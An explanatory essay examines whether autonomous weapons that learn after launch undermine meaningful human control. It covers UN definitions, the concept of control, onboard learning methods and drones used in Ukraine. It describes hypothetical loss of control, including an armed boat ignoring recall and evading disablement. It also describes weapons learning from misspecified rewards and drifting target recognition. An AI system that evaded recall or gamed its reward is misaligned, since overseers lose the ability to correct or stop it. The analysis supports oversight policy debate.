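# Do autonomous mobile weapons that learn in the field undermine meaningful human control?

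## What is a learning autonomous weapon, and what is meaningful human control?

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages (attacks) targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It may be an aerial drone, a ground vehicle, a boat or a stationary system. A learning autonomous weapon would also change its own behaviour after activation, based on what it encounters, without a person first approving the change.

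Meaningful human control requires people to keep enough understanding of an attack, influence over it and responsibility for it that the attack still counts as theirs. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but have not agreed on how much is enough.

The hard cases are mobile weapons that operate without a link, which is the radio or fibre-optic connection that lets a person view the weapon's sensor feed and direct or stop it. A pilot who flies a drone by radio can watch the screen and call off the attack. If the enemy jams the radio, or the weapon never had a link, any control people have over the attack must come from what they knew and did before launch.

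### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) gives the usual definition of autonomous weapons, which is based on function, not shape. It notes that many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a human operator makes every decision about force, and that some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence. According to the article, autonomous weapons are contentious because the person operating one may not know precisely which target it will hit, or when or where.

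The closest thing to an official definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which works under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 18 December 2025 draft of the group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as one or more weapons that work together with other technology as a single unit. The unit can identify, select and engage a target, and no human operator intervenes while it carries out those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. Despite the word "lethal" in the group's name, the description also covers weapons whose users intend only to destroy equipment or injure people.

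The group adopted its final version by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reported at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The adopted text kept the core of the draft. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, quotes it in translation as covering one or more weapons that can identify, select and strike a target by force without human intervention. Shortly before the adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record the group's understanding that the words "is capable of" govern the whole paragraph. He also said the group had considered proposals to go by a system's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. A drone with a mode in which it finds and strikes targets alone therefore stays in the category even if its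 manufacturer sells it as a piloted aircraft. The text is not yet binding. In November 2026, states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal force open, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Of the three verbs in the definition, only "select" needs explaining. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari treats selection as the core of the concept because it separates autonomous weapons from software that advises a human and from weapons that carry force to a target a human has already chosen. Even so, people never hand over the choice entirely. They decide which kinds of thing are lawful targets, build the profile that the weapon compares with its sensor readings, and set how close a match has to be. They leave the machine to identify individual targets of those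 kinds. Sari distinguishes deciding that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives from establishing that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not an ice-cream van.

The chair drew much the same line. If officers send a weapon against a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the target themselves. If they give the weapon a class of targets and it selects which members to strike, it is an autonomous weapon.

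The Harpy, a weapon already in service, shows how this works in practice. Made by Israel Aerospace Industries, it is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles until it detects something to hit. Its operators can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, it aborts the attack. People chose hostile radars as the type of target and assembled the library, but nobody chose the specific radar it attacks.

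### Moving, perceiving, attacking without a link, learning

The abilities to drive autonomously, see, shoot and learn are separate, and ordinary machines have some of them without the others. People discussing robot weapons tend to treat all four as a single invention.

A landmine attacks without a link. The soldier who buried it may be far away, or dead. But the mine doesn't move and doesn't learn, and its perception may amount to a pressure plate that cannot tell a soldier from a child. (Whether a mine "selects" its victim in the UN group's sense is open to argument. The December draft left room for excluding certain types of system.)

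A guided missile can move and perceive. A seeker in its nose tracks heat or a radar reflection, and the missile steers towards it. Many such missiles can attack without a link after firing, but they do not select their own targets, because a person has already chosen the aircraft to attack. The missile also does not alter its own guidance in flight.

A piloted drone depends on its link to a human operator. Its cameras send images to somebody in a control room, who decides whether to fire. If the connection is cut, the attack stops, unless the makers have designed the drone to do something else in that case.

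A robot vacuum cleaner moves, perceives and, in many models, learns. It maps the flat over its first few runs and changes its route when somebody moves the sofa. Nobody approves the new route, and nobody needs to, because a mistake would at worst cause minor damage.

The Harpy combines the first three properties, but nothing in Sari's description of it involves learning in flight. Its signature library holds only what people put there. A weapon can therefore be fully autonomous without learning. Learning is also possible under closer human control. A drone whose pilot approves every shot could carry recognition software that alters itself during the flight, so the pilot would be approving suggestions from a slightly different program each hour. Because learning is separate from autonomy, it has to be argued for or against separately.

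### Learning before launch and learning after it

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing every rule by hand. Engineers run a program on many examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers are right often enough. Doing this before the machine is used, or back at base between missions, is called offline learning. If the weights then stay fixed while the machine is in use, the model is called frozen.

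According to Sari, Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided glide bomb, is a weapon with offline learning. Its automatic target recognition mode learns the characteristics of target types before launch. In flight, it compares images from the bomb's camera with those characteristics, without learning further.

A frozen model can still react to things it has not encountered before. When a drone swerves around an unfamiliar tree, the rule that turns camera images into steering does not change, so the drone has not learned anything. People often call a weapon "adaptive" when they mean only that it responds to its surroundings in this way.

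In onboard learning, the machine itself changes the rule that governs its behaviour after activation, using its own data and without a person approving the change. For example, a drone ordered to attack armoured vehicles might keep meeting vehicles under a type of camouflage net that was not in its training examples. Over some hours, its software might adjust what it treats as an armoured vehicle. Given the same photograph of a netted shape, the drone would have flown past in the morning but would attack in the afternoon. Such changes can be as slight as a corrected map, or they can alter the weights of the recognition software. If the drone had instead brought its recordings home, and engineers had retrained the software, tested it and loaded it back, that would be offline learning, even if they did it overnight.

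### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" is much newer than autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces it to a 2013 report on British policy towards such weapons by the non-governmental organisation Article 36. By May 2014, when the parties to the conventional weapons treaty held their first talks on the subject, the phrase had become a major theme. Many who used it wanted a ban and expected that autonomous weapons would rarely meet that standard.

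Horowitz and Scharre found several concerns behind the idea of meaningful human control. The first is accountability. If an autonomous weapon strikes the wrong people, perhaps no human is accountable for their deaths, because no human selected them as targets. The second is moral. Machines are not moral agents, and some writers hold that a human should make decisions such as weighing likely civilian deaths against a military advantage, even if a machine could make them lawfully. The last is safety. Armies generally do not want weapons they cannot control, but a country under pressure may accept more risk than usual, and a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could in theory hit a large number of wrong targets.

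Supporters of the phrase also disagreed about its legal standing. Some saw it only as a principle for designing and using weapons so that attacks comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Others wanted to add a new requirement to that law, so that an attack could follow every existing rule and still be illegal because it lacked human control.

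What bothered Horowitz and Scharre was that nobody had said what "meaningful" meant. Left undefined, they warned, the phrase could turn into a platitude that seems to settle the matter and doesn't. So they compared what its advocates had written with how people use weapons already. A fighter pilot may have a few seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. Everything that the pilot knows about it comes from sensors and processors, and computers then steer the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful human control. Any standard that demanded long reflection, or eyes on the target, would rule out much of modern air combat. They ended up with three components:

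1. The people operating the weapon make informed, conscious decisions about its use.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it effectively.

The list doesn't require a communications link or a person who can veto the strike at the last second. In principle, a commander could meet every item on it and then launch a weapon that no one can call back. The standard is therefore more permissive of autonomous weapons than many campaigners had in mind. But a commander has to know a lot to meet it. The second item requires people to understand the weapon, and the testing in the third is of little use unless the weapon they launch behaves like the one they tested.

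States have never adopted these components, and in the UN group they have not agreed on the word "meaningful" either. The December draft refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Türkiye stated before the adoption in September 2026 that such references do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and Russia wants each state to decide what forms control should take. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), by contrast, describes the need for meaningful human control as urgent and calls for binding rules. Sari criticises the expression itself because he thinks it frames the problem but gives little guidance on what the law requires in a concrete case. That is a fair criticism of the slogan, but the three components are more definite, and a learning weapon could fail to meet them.

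### Control failure and loss of control

The word "control" covers two different fears. One is a control failure, which is a single attack that the commander did not intend. For example, the software in a munition launched to hunt rocket launchers might match an ice-cream van to the target profile, and the munition would dive and wrongly kill people. The munition destroys itself in the attack, so there is nothing left to regain control of.

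Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Any example has to be hypothetical. An armed patrol boat would fit the definition, even without firing a shot, if it stopped responding to its owner's recall order, continued after its mission ended, refueled at automated depots, and evaded every attempt to find or disable it.

A broken radio alone does not amount to loss of control. A loitering munition with no link and forty minutes of fuel is beyond anyone's reach only until the fuel runs out. The December draft would have states ensure that they can deactivate an autonomous weapon in good time, or that it carries a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. A working mechanism of that kind would cut most runaway scenarios short. The scale of the harm does not turn a control failure into loss of control either. The malfunction that worries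 Horowitz and Scharre, in which one weapon strikes many wrong targets, could be a massacre, but it would still be a series of control failures if the weapon then ran out of ammunition or somebody managed to switch it off. Better target recognition would help against control failures but not in the case of the boat.

### Why learning might matter

The case against learning weapons is that people control a distant weapon by knowing beforehand how it will behave, and learning changes that behavior.

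Suppose testers show a weapon's recognition software 10,000 images of civilian lorries and it mistakes 20 of them for rocket launchers, an error rate of 0.2 per cent. A commander might accept that rate on an empty steppe but refuse it near a motorway, or might shorten the mission or allow one attack instead of five. Now suppose the software changes itself for six hours in the field. The error rate may have risen to 2 per cent, or it may just as well have fallen to 0.05 per cent, since the purpose of learning is to improve. Nobody has measured the new rate, and the commander decided to launch based on a figure for software that is no longer running. The objection therefore applies even when learning improves the weapon, because the commander still knows less about it than on the day of the test.

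Sari's account of the law supports the same conclusion, although it is not about learning in the field. He holds that a machine may do part of the checking of a target only if the operator can anticipate how it will do so and can account afterwards for how it did. He based this on a June 2026 draft that required the main functions of an autonomous weapon to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report no longer mentions any of these four requirements.

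A commander never knows everything about a weapon, and may not need to if the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks stay fixed. The UN group's December draft would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify such mission parameters without human intervention, and it names "real-time machine learning" as one way that might happen. Whether this is enough protection depends on how each parameter is defined. Coordinates define an area and a clock measures a duration, but "rocket launcher" means whatever the recognition software matches to it. A weapon ordered to attack rocket launchers in one valley until dusk could hit an ice-cream van without any parameter changing, because what the software matches to "rocket launcher" had shifted since the morning.

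## How does a machine learn while it is in the field?

A machine that learns in the field compares its sensor readings with its software's predictions, or with the results its designers wanted, and changes some of its stored numbers to shrink the difference. Methods differ in how many numbers they change. A drone may re-estimate a dozen coefficients that describe the wind, or it may alter every weight in the network that flies it. Methods also differ in where the correction comes from, which is the harder problem for a weapon. The public evidence comes from robotics laboratories that work with small drones, walking machines and off-road vehicles, and it does not establish whether armies use these methods.

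### The gradient step

Most of these methods rest on one piece of arithmetic, which engineers call a gradient step:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L

The symbol θ (theta) stands for the numbers that the machine may change, such as the weights of a neural network, and t counts the updates. L is the loss, a single figure that is higher the worse the machine has done. For each number in θ, the gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little. The minus sign means that each number moves in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η (eta) scales the size of the step.

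If a weight is 0.80 and the slope of the loss at that point is 2, a learning rate of 0.01 gives a new weight of 0.80 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.78. Training adjusts all the network's weights at once in this way and repeats the step many times. Designers who prefer to score success use a reward instead of a loss and change the minus to a plus, which is equivalent.

The formula works for any L. In an office, engineers get L by showing the network photographs that people have labelled. A machine on its own has to build L from its sensor data, and if L is badly chosen, the machine learns bad behaviour as efficiently as it would have learned good behaviour.

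### Re-estimating the wind

Adaptive flight control changes the least, and engineers used it long before deep learning. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, combined it with a neural network. They flew a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, in winds whose force on the drone is very hard to calculate from physics. They wrote that force as a product:

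force ≈ φ(state) × a

Here φ (phi) is a neural network. It takes in the drone's speed, tilt and motor commands and outputs features, which are typical patterns of how air pushes on such a drone. The list a holds 12 coefficients that give the strength of each pattern in the current wind. The team trained φ beforehand on 12 minutes of flight data, two minutes in each of six wind conditions, and then froze it. During training, they penalised φ when a second network, trained to identify the wind condition from the features, could do so easily. This was meant to keep information about any particular wind out of φ, so that only the 12 coefficients need to change in flight.

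In a made-up example with one feature, the feature φ is 2 and its coefficient a is 1.0, so the predicted force φa is 2 newtons. The real force y, calculated from the drone's acceleration, is 3 newtons. The loss is half the squared error, L = ½(φa − y)², and its slope with respect to a is φ(φa − y) = 2 × (2 − 3) = −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the coefficient becomes 1.0 − 0.1 × (−2) = 1.2, which raises the predicted force to 2.4 newtons. The next update raises it to 2.64. The controller uses the motors to cancel the predicted force, so a more accurate prediction keeps the drone closer to its path.

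The rule that the drone actually used has two more terms:

da/dt = −λa − PφᵀR⁻¹(φa − y) + Pφᵀs

The middle term is the step from the example, with P and R in place of a fixed learning rate. P makes the steps larger when the coefficients are uncertain, and R makes them smaller when the force measurement is noisy. The term with λ makes old estimates fade. The last term corrects the coefficients using s, which measures how far the drone has strayed from its planned position and speed.

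In a wind of 12.1 metres per second, about twice the highest speed in the training data, the drone strayed from a figure-eight course by 8.7 centimetres on average. It strayed by 21.6 centimetres with a conventional nonlinear controller and by 10.1 centimetres with the better of two established adaptive controllers. An update took about 3 milliseconds on the drone's onboard Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card.

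Because so little changes in flight, O'Connell and colleagues could prove that the tracking error shrinks to within a bound that depends on how well the features fit the air, on sensor noise and on how fast the wind shifts. They thought it impossible at the time to adapt a whole network on board at the speed of the control loop, and warned that trying could produce unpredictable outputs and make the drone unstable. The drone's course was set outside the learning system, so changing the 12 coefficients could not give it a new destination.

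### Adapting without changing a weight

A network can also adapt while every one of its weights stays fixed, provided it has a memory. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, built a quadrotor controller with only 2,084 weights. Sixteen further numbers, the hidden state, serve as its memory, and the network recalculates them at every control step:

h(t+1) = g(h(t), o(t))

In this formula, h is the hidden state, o is the latest set of sensor readings, and g is a computation that never changes. The motor commands depend on h, so the same readings can lead to different commands depending on how the drone has responded since the controller started.

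To train the network to use its memory, the team first simulated 1,000 different quadrotors and trained a separate controller for each by trial and error. They then trained the small network to imitate all 1,000 controllers without telling it which drone it was flying, so it had to work out which one to imitate from the drone's movements. The team later found that a linear formula could estimate a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the network's hidden state, accounting for about 95 per cent of the variation.

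Eschmann and colleagues ran this one controller on ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. On a fast figure-eight course, the typical error was 20 centimetres. On one of the small drones it was 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for a controller trained for that drone alone. The drones kept flying when the team fitted mismatched propellers, rested a tool on a drone in flight, or switched the controller on in mid-air at 4.5 metres per second. But the controller held height poorly on a simulated drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12; its training had covered ratios only up to 5. A fixed policy without adaptation does worse outside its training range, and *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives that failure in an earlier controller as the reason for adding adaptation.

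For questions of control, this drone belongs with frozen models, although its behaviour changes with experience and everyday speech would call that onboard learning. Its weights are frozen, and its hidden state starts afresh each time somebody activates the controller. Before launch, testers can examine the same g that will run in the air, but they have to try it on sequences of events and not just on single readings.

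### Retraining a recogniser on its own output

Recognition software has to work with camera images that don't come with the right answer attached. Engineers have still found ways for a detector (a network that draws boxes around objects in a picture and names them) to keep changing its weights in use, which they call test-time adaptation. *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) sorts the methods for detectors into two main groups.

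One way a machine can learn in the field is feature alignment. During training, engineers record statistics of the network's internal features, such as their averages and variances. Fog or dusk changes those statistics. The method uses the mismatch as its loss and adjusts the network until the statistics match again. This loss contains no information about what is in the picture.

In the other line, pseudo-box learning, the detector's own confident outputs stand in for labels. *FogTTA* (2026) uses two copies of a detector, a "teacher" and a "student". The teacher draws boxes on each incoming image and discards those below a confidence threshold. The student takes gradient steps towards reproducing the boxes that remain. Then the teacher's weights move a little way towards the student's:

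teacher ← m × teacher + (1 − m) × student

When m is 0.999, a teacher weight of 0.500 and a student weight of 0.600 give a new teacher weight of 0.5001. Because the average changes slowly, one strange image has little effect on the detector.

A stricter threshold lets through fewer mistakes but gives the student less to learn from. Suppose 100 vehicles stand in the fog. A strict threshold might keep 40 boxes, 39 of them correct. A lenient one might keep 90, of which 75 are vehicles and 15 are hay bales. The student is then trained to call hay bales vehicles, because the update treats confident mistakes the same as confident correct detections. Some methods adapt to more than new weather. *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) adapts a large, broadly trained model to kinds of object outside the fixed list that earlier methods assumed.

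A ground robot can measure how rough the ground is instead of guessing. In *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) used such measurements to label what a robot's camera saw. As the robot crosses a patch of gravel, for example, its joint motors and motion sensors register the roughness. The software compares those readings with readings from five minutes of driving on a smooth reference surface, converts them into a score between 0 and 1, and assigns the score to the part of the earlier image that showed the gravel. The recognition network then learns to predict the score from the image alone. Most of the network is pretrained and stays frozen, and only a small part at the end changes. The team tested the method on about 50,000 images that a four-legged robot and a wheeled one had recorded on 11 kinds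 of terrain.

A weapon could in principle learn to recognize targets in the same way. If a drone's radio receiver identified a hostile radar by its signal, the software could label the camera image of that spot "radar" and learn what radar vehicles look like. The label would be no more accurate than the receiver, and it would also apply to anything else parked there.

### Rewriting the whole policy

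A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into commands for its motors. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and updates its policy in gradient steps towards actions that earn more. Every weight in the policy may change, but people fix the reward and the range of commands the policy can output.

Plain trial and error needs an enormous amount of practice. In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) shortened it by letting the policy practise in a simulator while the real drone was in the air. Three processes ran side by side. The first flew the drone and kept a recording of the last few seconds of flight. The second compared the recording with a simple physical model every 3 seconds and trained small networks to predict the difference, so that the simulator came to include the current wind and load.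 The third trained the policy in the corrected simulator every 5 seconds, and each round took about 1.5 seconds. The simulator was differentiable, which means the program could calculate directly how a small change in each of the policy's weights would alter the flight and hence the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to estimate that effect from many noisy attempts.

In simulated flights with a strong constant disturbance, the adapting drone hovered an average of 10.5 centimetres from its target point, compared with 55.2 centimetres for a conventional adaptive controller and 23.1 for a learned policy that did not update in flight. The advantage depended on the disturbance being unfamiliar. On a circular course in calm air, the policy that did not update was more accurate than the adapting one. For real flights, the team attached a stand to the underside of a 190-gram drone, bringing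 its total mass to 260 grams, and aimed a fan at it. The drone settled after two or three updates.

The same Zurich laboratory then used the approach to make a drone fly faster. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that flew back and forth, starting at a cautious top speed of 2.0 metres per second and reaching 7.3 after about 100 seconds of flight. The software kept shortening the time allowed for the course as long as the predicted deviation stayed below a threshold, and lengthened it when the deviation grew too large. When the team clipped the propeller tips or added a 60-gram load, a single update of the drone's model removed most of the new error. The designers had fixed the shape of the course and the threshold. The drone ended up flying close to that threshold because the loss function rewarded speed until the penalty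 for deviation outweighed the gain.

Both drones' learning ran on a separate workstation with a powerful desktop graphics card, which also sent the commands. An external motion-capture system tracked each drone's position. A weapon without a communications link would have to carry equivalent equipment or manage without it.

Learning in the field is less advanced for legged robots because they can fall over. In *Growable and Interpretable Neural Control with Online Continual Learning*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) had a physical six-legged robot learn several skills, including walking, climbing a slope and bouncing, within an hour and without human intervention. Two-legged robots are much less stable. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained two models of humanoid robot to walk in simulation with 14 minutes' worth of practice each, using a reward calculated only from the motion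 sensor in the robot's body. Each robot fell about 440 times. When the researchers removed two parts of the method, stiff joint control and mirrored copies of the recorded movements, the robots fell more than 2,000 times on average, and in half the runs they did not learn to walk within the 83 minutes of practice allowed. Bohlinger and Peters note that four-legged robots already learn to walk within minutes in the real world.

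### Nobody marks the answers

The successes in flying and walking all relied on a plentiful learning signal. A motion sensor takes a measurement at every control step, even when no one is watching. At 50 steps per second, the humanoids in Bohlinger and Peters's simulation collected about 42,000 scored steps in 14 minutes. Physical robots often still need outside help to learn. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a second robot kept the humanoid safe as it learned, supplied the reward, detected failures and put it back on its feet.

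Attacks give a weapon few outcomes to learn from. A weapon allowed to carry out five attacks gets at most five. A loitering munition gets none, because it destroys itself in the attack, and another munition could learn from the outcome only if a person or another system passed on the data.

The outcomes of attacks are also hard to judge. If the designers reward the weapon when a radar stops transmitting after an attack, they may be rewarding it when the crew has only switched the radar off. A reward for starting fires would count a lorry full of heating oil for a hospital the same as a lorry full of shells. Whether an attack was correct depends on what the object was, who was using it and who was nearby, and often nobody can establish this until investigators have visited the site. A camera in the air can measure heat and movement, but if designers base the reward on either, the weapon will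 learn to produce more heat or less movement, which isn't the same as choosing lawful targets.

Some test-time methods fill the gap with occasional rough feedback from a person, but a weapon without a communications link can't receive it. Such a weapon could still learn to fly from the real consequences of its actions, as the laboratory drones did. For target recognition, it would have to rely on its own predictions or on another of its sensors, and neither can show that an attack was wrong.

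### Catastrophic forgetting

New learning can also erase old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies it as a significant barrier to learning tasks in sequence. It happens because a network stores all its skills in the same weights, and each gradient step changes those weights to reduce the loss L on incoming data. If that data includes no old examples, L does not measure the damage to old skills. A recogniser that spends six hours adapting to desert could get worse at recognising things in snow without any warning sign, because none of the incoming data shows snow.

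The size of the loss varies widely. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite falls in performance of between 5 and 70 per cent in earlier work on robots. Engineers have several remedies, none of them complete:

- Replay mixes stored old examples in with the new ones. Hindel and colleagues keep 200 stored image features for this and weight the replay part of the loss 20 times as heavily as the part for new terrain. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting when such models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements, learned from one set of real robot data after another. Stability depended on setting up the replay properly.
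- Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the loss for changing weights that mattered in earlier tasks. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) it reduced forgetting, but the system still didn't keep its earlier performance, and adjusting the settings hardly helped.
- Some methods update only selectively. *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (2026) stores no past data. A second model regenerates old experiences, and the system decides what to update according to how uncertain those recollections are.
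- The six-legged robot added a new sub-network when its sensor readings and rewards no longer matched its predictions. Old skills stayed in their own part of the controller.

Researchers have not settled which type of algorithm forgets least. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) compared three classes on an automatic parking task, with bays at four different angles presented one after another. They found the algorithms oversensitive to settings that engineers have to choose in advance. This is a bigger problem in the field than in a laboratory, because a machine in the field gets only one run, while engineers in a laboratory can repeat the training.

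### Computing power

Using a network takes far less calculation than training it. The RAPTOR controller needs less than a tenth of the capacity of the smallest drones' processors, but gradient steps through a large recognition network need much more. According to *AdaptFly* (2025), drones that can perform fewer than about 10 trillion operations per second can navigate and detect objects but lack the capacity to adapt by gradient steps in real time. The paper proposes that drones share what they have adapted, which requires them to communicate.

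The computing limit will probably weaken as processors improve and engineers find ways to train a model by changing fewer of its numbers. Pan and colleagues got about the same accuracy when they froze the original policy and trained only a small addition to it. Faster processors won't fix the shortage of feedback about targets.

### What touches flight and what touches targets

Adaptive flight control, as in Neural-Fly, affects only how a drone flies. It estimates a force, which can change how well the drone holds its course in a gale and perhaps whether it arrives. Learning also affects only flight in the RAPTOR controller and in both Zurich drones, which learned to follow a course that people had drawn. The ground robots' terrain learning affects their choice of route. If a weapon's designers kept such a module separate from the software that recognises targets, no amount of learning in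 it would change the target profile.

A recogniser that retrains itself affects which targets a weapon selects, as with the drone that began to attack vehicles under camouflage nets. Methods that learn new kinds of object can change target selection the most. Feature alignment changes the same network, so even though it is meant only to correct for fog or dusk, it can raise a borderline shape's score above the threshold for attack.

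Reinforcement learning can change how a weapon moves, how it selects targets, or both, depending on what the policy outputs. A policy that outputs only thrust and turning rates can't select a target. If designers train a single network to turn camera images into both movement and weapon release, each gradient step adjusts flying and target selection together, and testers can't freeze either one separately. Aiming falls between movement and target selection, because a gun that learns to aim ahead of a moving vehicle changes where its rounds land but not what it is shooting at.

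The type of learning therefore doesn't by itself determine whether learning affects targeting. Even a frozen network with a memory could affect targeting if its designers used it for recognition, because it might label the same image differently depending on what the camera had captured in the minutes before.

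## Do weapons in use today learn in the field?

All documented learning in today's weapons happens before launch. Engineers collect combat video, train recognition software on it and load the result onto a drone, which uses that version throughout its mission. There is no publicly confirmed case of a weapon changing its own target recognition during a mission. But the public record is thin, because armies keep their software secret and most attack drones destroy theirs when they explode.

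Autonomy without learning has spread much faster, mainly because of jamming.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

Small first-person-view (FPV) drones do much of the attacking in Ukraine. The pilot steers by the picture from the drone's camera, so the attack usually fails if the radio link fails. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. They described Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment out to about 200 or 300 metres, which is where a pilot most needs the picture. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, and a lorry doing 64 kilometres an hour covers 36 to 53 metres in that time.

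Manufacturers have responded with last-mile guidance, in which a small computer, sometimes with its own camera, flies the drone at the end of its approach. With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot enters a PIN before the mission to unlock the targeting function, flies to the area and looks for a target in an enlarged part of the video. Once the pilot locks on to a point, the onboard computer steers the drone into it. If the radio still works, the pilot can adjust the aim, for example towards thinner armour. If the radio has failed, the attack goes ahead and nobody can call it off. The Fourth Law's rival module costs between $50 and $100. The pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target, and one algorithm tracks the target while another flies the drone. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that such drones fly the final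 100 to 1,000 metres alone.

A person has chosen the individual vehicle in these attacks, so a drone in this mode is closer to a guided missile than an autonomous weapon.

Russia does the same thing on a large scale with the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone of foam and plywood that first cost about $300. Bondar (2026) explains in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the operator locks on to a target, and the software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, with or without a link to the operator. The software does not classify the shape as a tank or anything else, so it would not detect the change if the lock slipped from a tank to a passing car. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, a more expensive loitering munition.

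In the Lancet attacks that Bondar describes, a reconnaissance drone finds possible targets, and the crew at a ground station chooses one and sends its coordinates and image to the Lancet. One Lancet operator told an interviewer that he can switch on an AI function called "Ira" that takes over the final approach. The maker, Zala Aero, has credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian drone boats. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike doubted that software controlled the final approach, because the manoeuvres looked like those of a human pilot.

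The claim that the models in these drones are frozen is an inference. CSIS describes one Ukrainian recogniser, ZIR, as pretrained, and accounts of the other systems contain no sign of training in flight. The Molniya's homing system has no target classes to relearn. Tracking software may be a small exception, since some trackers update their stored image of an object as it turns or moves into shade. Strictly speaking, this is onboard learning, but it covers only the appearance of a target that has already been chosen. If the update goes wrong, the drone may shift from that target to something beside it.

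### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone defeats jamming without any autonomy. It unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it as it flies, and pulses of light in the fibre carry video to the pilot and steering commands to the drone. Radio jammers don't affect these signals, and hills don't block them. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment.

The drone has to lift all of the fibre at take-off, even the kilometres it will need only at the end. Bondar notes that this extra weight reduces the explosive load and the flight time, and that the Molniya's homing software gives comparable protection against jamming without reducing either. FPV drones have had to grow to carry additional equipment, from 7 inches in 2022 to as much as 13 inches by 2024 and 2025, according to a speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*.

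Fibre can also snag or break, which cuts the pilot's link to the drone just as jamming would. Each drone also needs a pilot for the whole flight, a drawback for an army that is short of people. So an army may give up fibre because of its limits on range, payload and staffing, and also give up the pilot's control over the last seconds of flight.

### Ground robots, sea drones and long-range drones

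In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The robots fired machine guns and cleared mines. CSIS calls the attack the first fully unmanned operation, but people still operated the machines by remote control. Companies sell recognition software that improves the aim of gun turrets, which soldiers can mount on ground robots. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to put autonomous navigation into ground vehicles.

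Developers also still had to extend what they had built for aerial drones to sea and undersea drones. The Magura V7, a Ukrainian drone boat, reportedly carries American Sidewinder missiles for use against aircraft. A Sidewinder homes in on heat after launch, but that isn't evidence that the boat selects its own targets.

Ukraine's long-range drones fly much further on their own. Planners give them a route that usually has more than 1,000 waypoints, and an onboard computer finds the drone's position by comparing camera images with stored satellite and terrain data. The best known is the Lyutyi, which reportedly accounts for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One operator told CSIS that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages describing the target and the flight minute by minute. People have therefore chosen the refinery well before take-off. Operators also mostly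 fly the final approach by hand, more than 1,250 kilometres away in his example. Ukrainian officials would not explain how operators keep a link at that distance.

### Is a fully autonomous weapon hard to point to?

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone could easily name a fully autonomous weapon that a military has "successfully deployed" so far. They use this claim to argue that the worry about such weapons is based mainly on theory, but they make the claim in passing and do not survey weapons in service.

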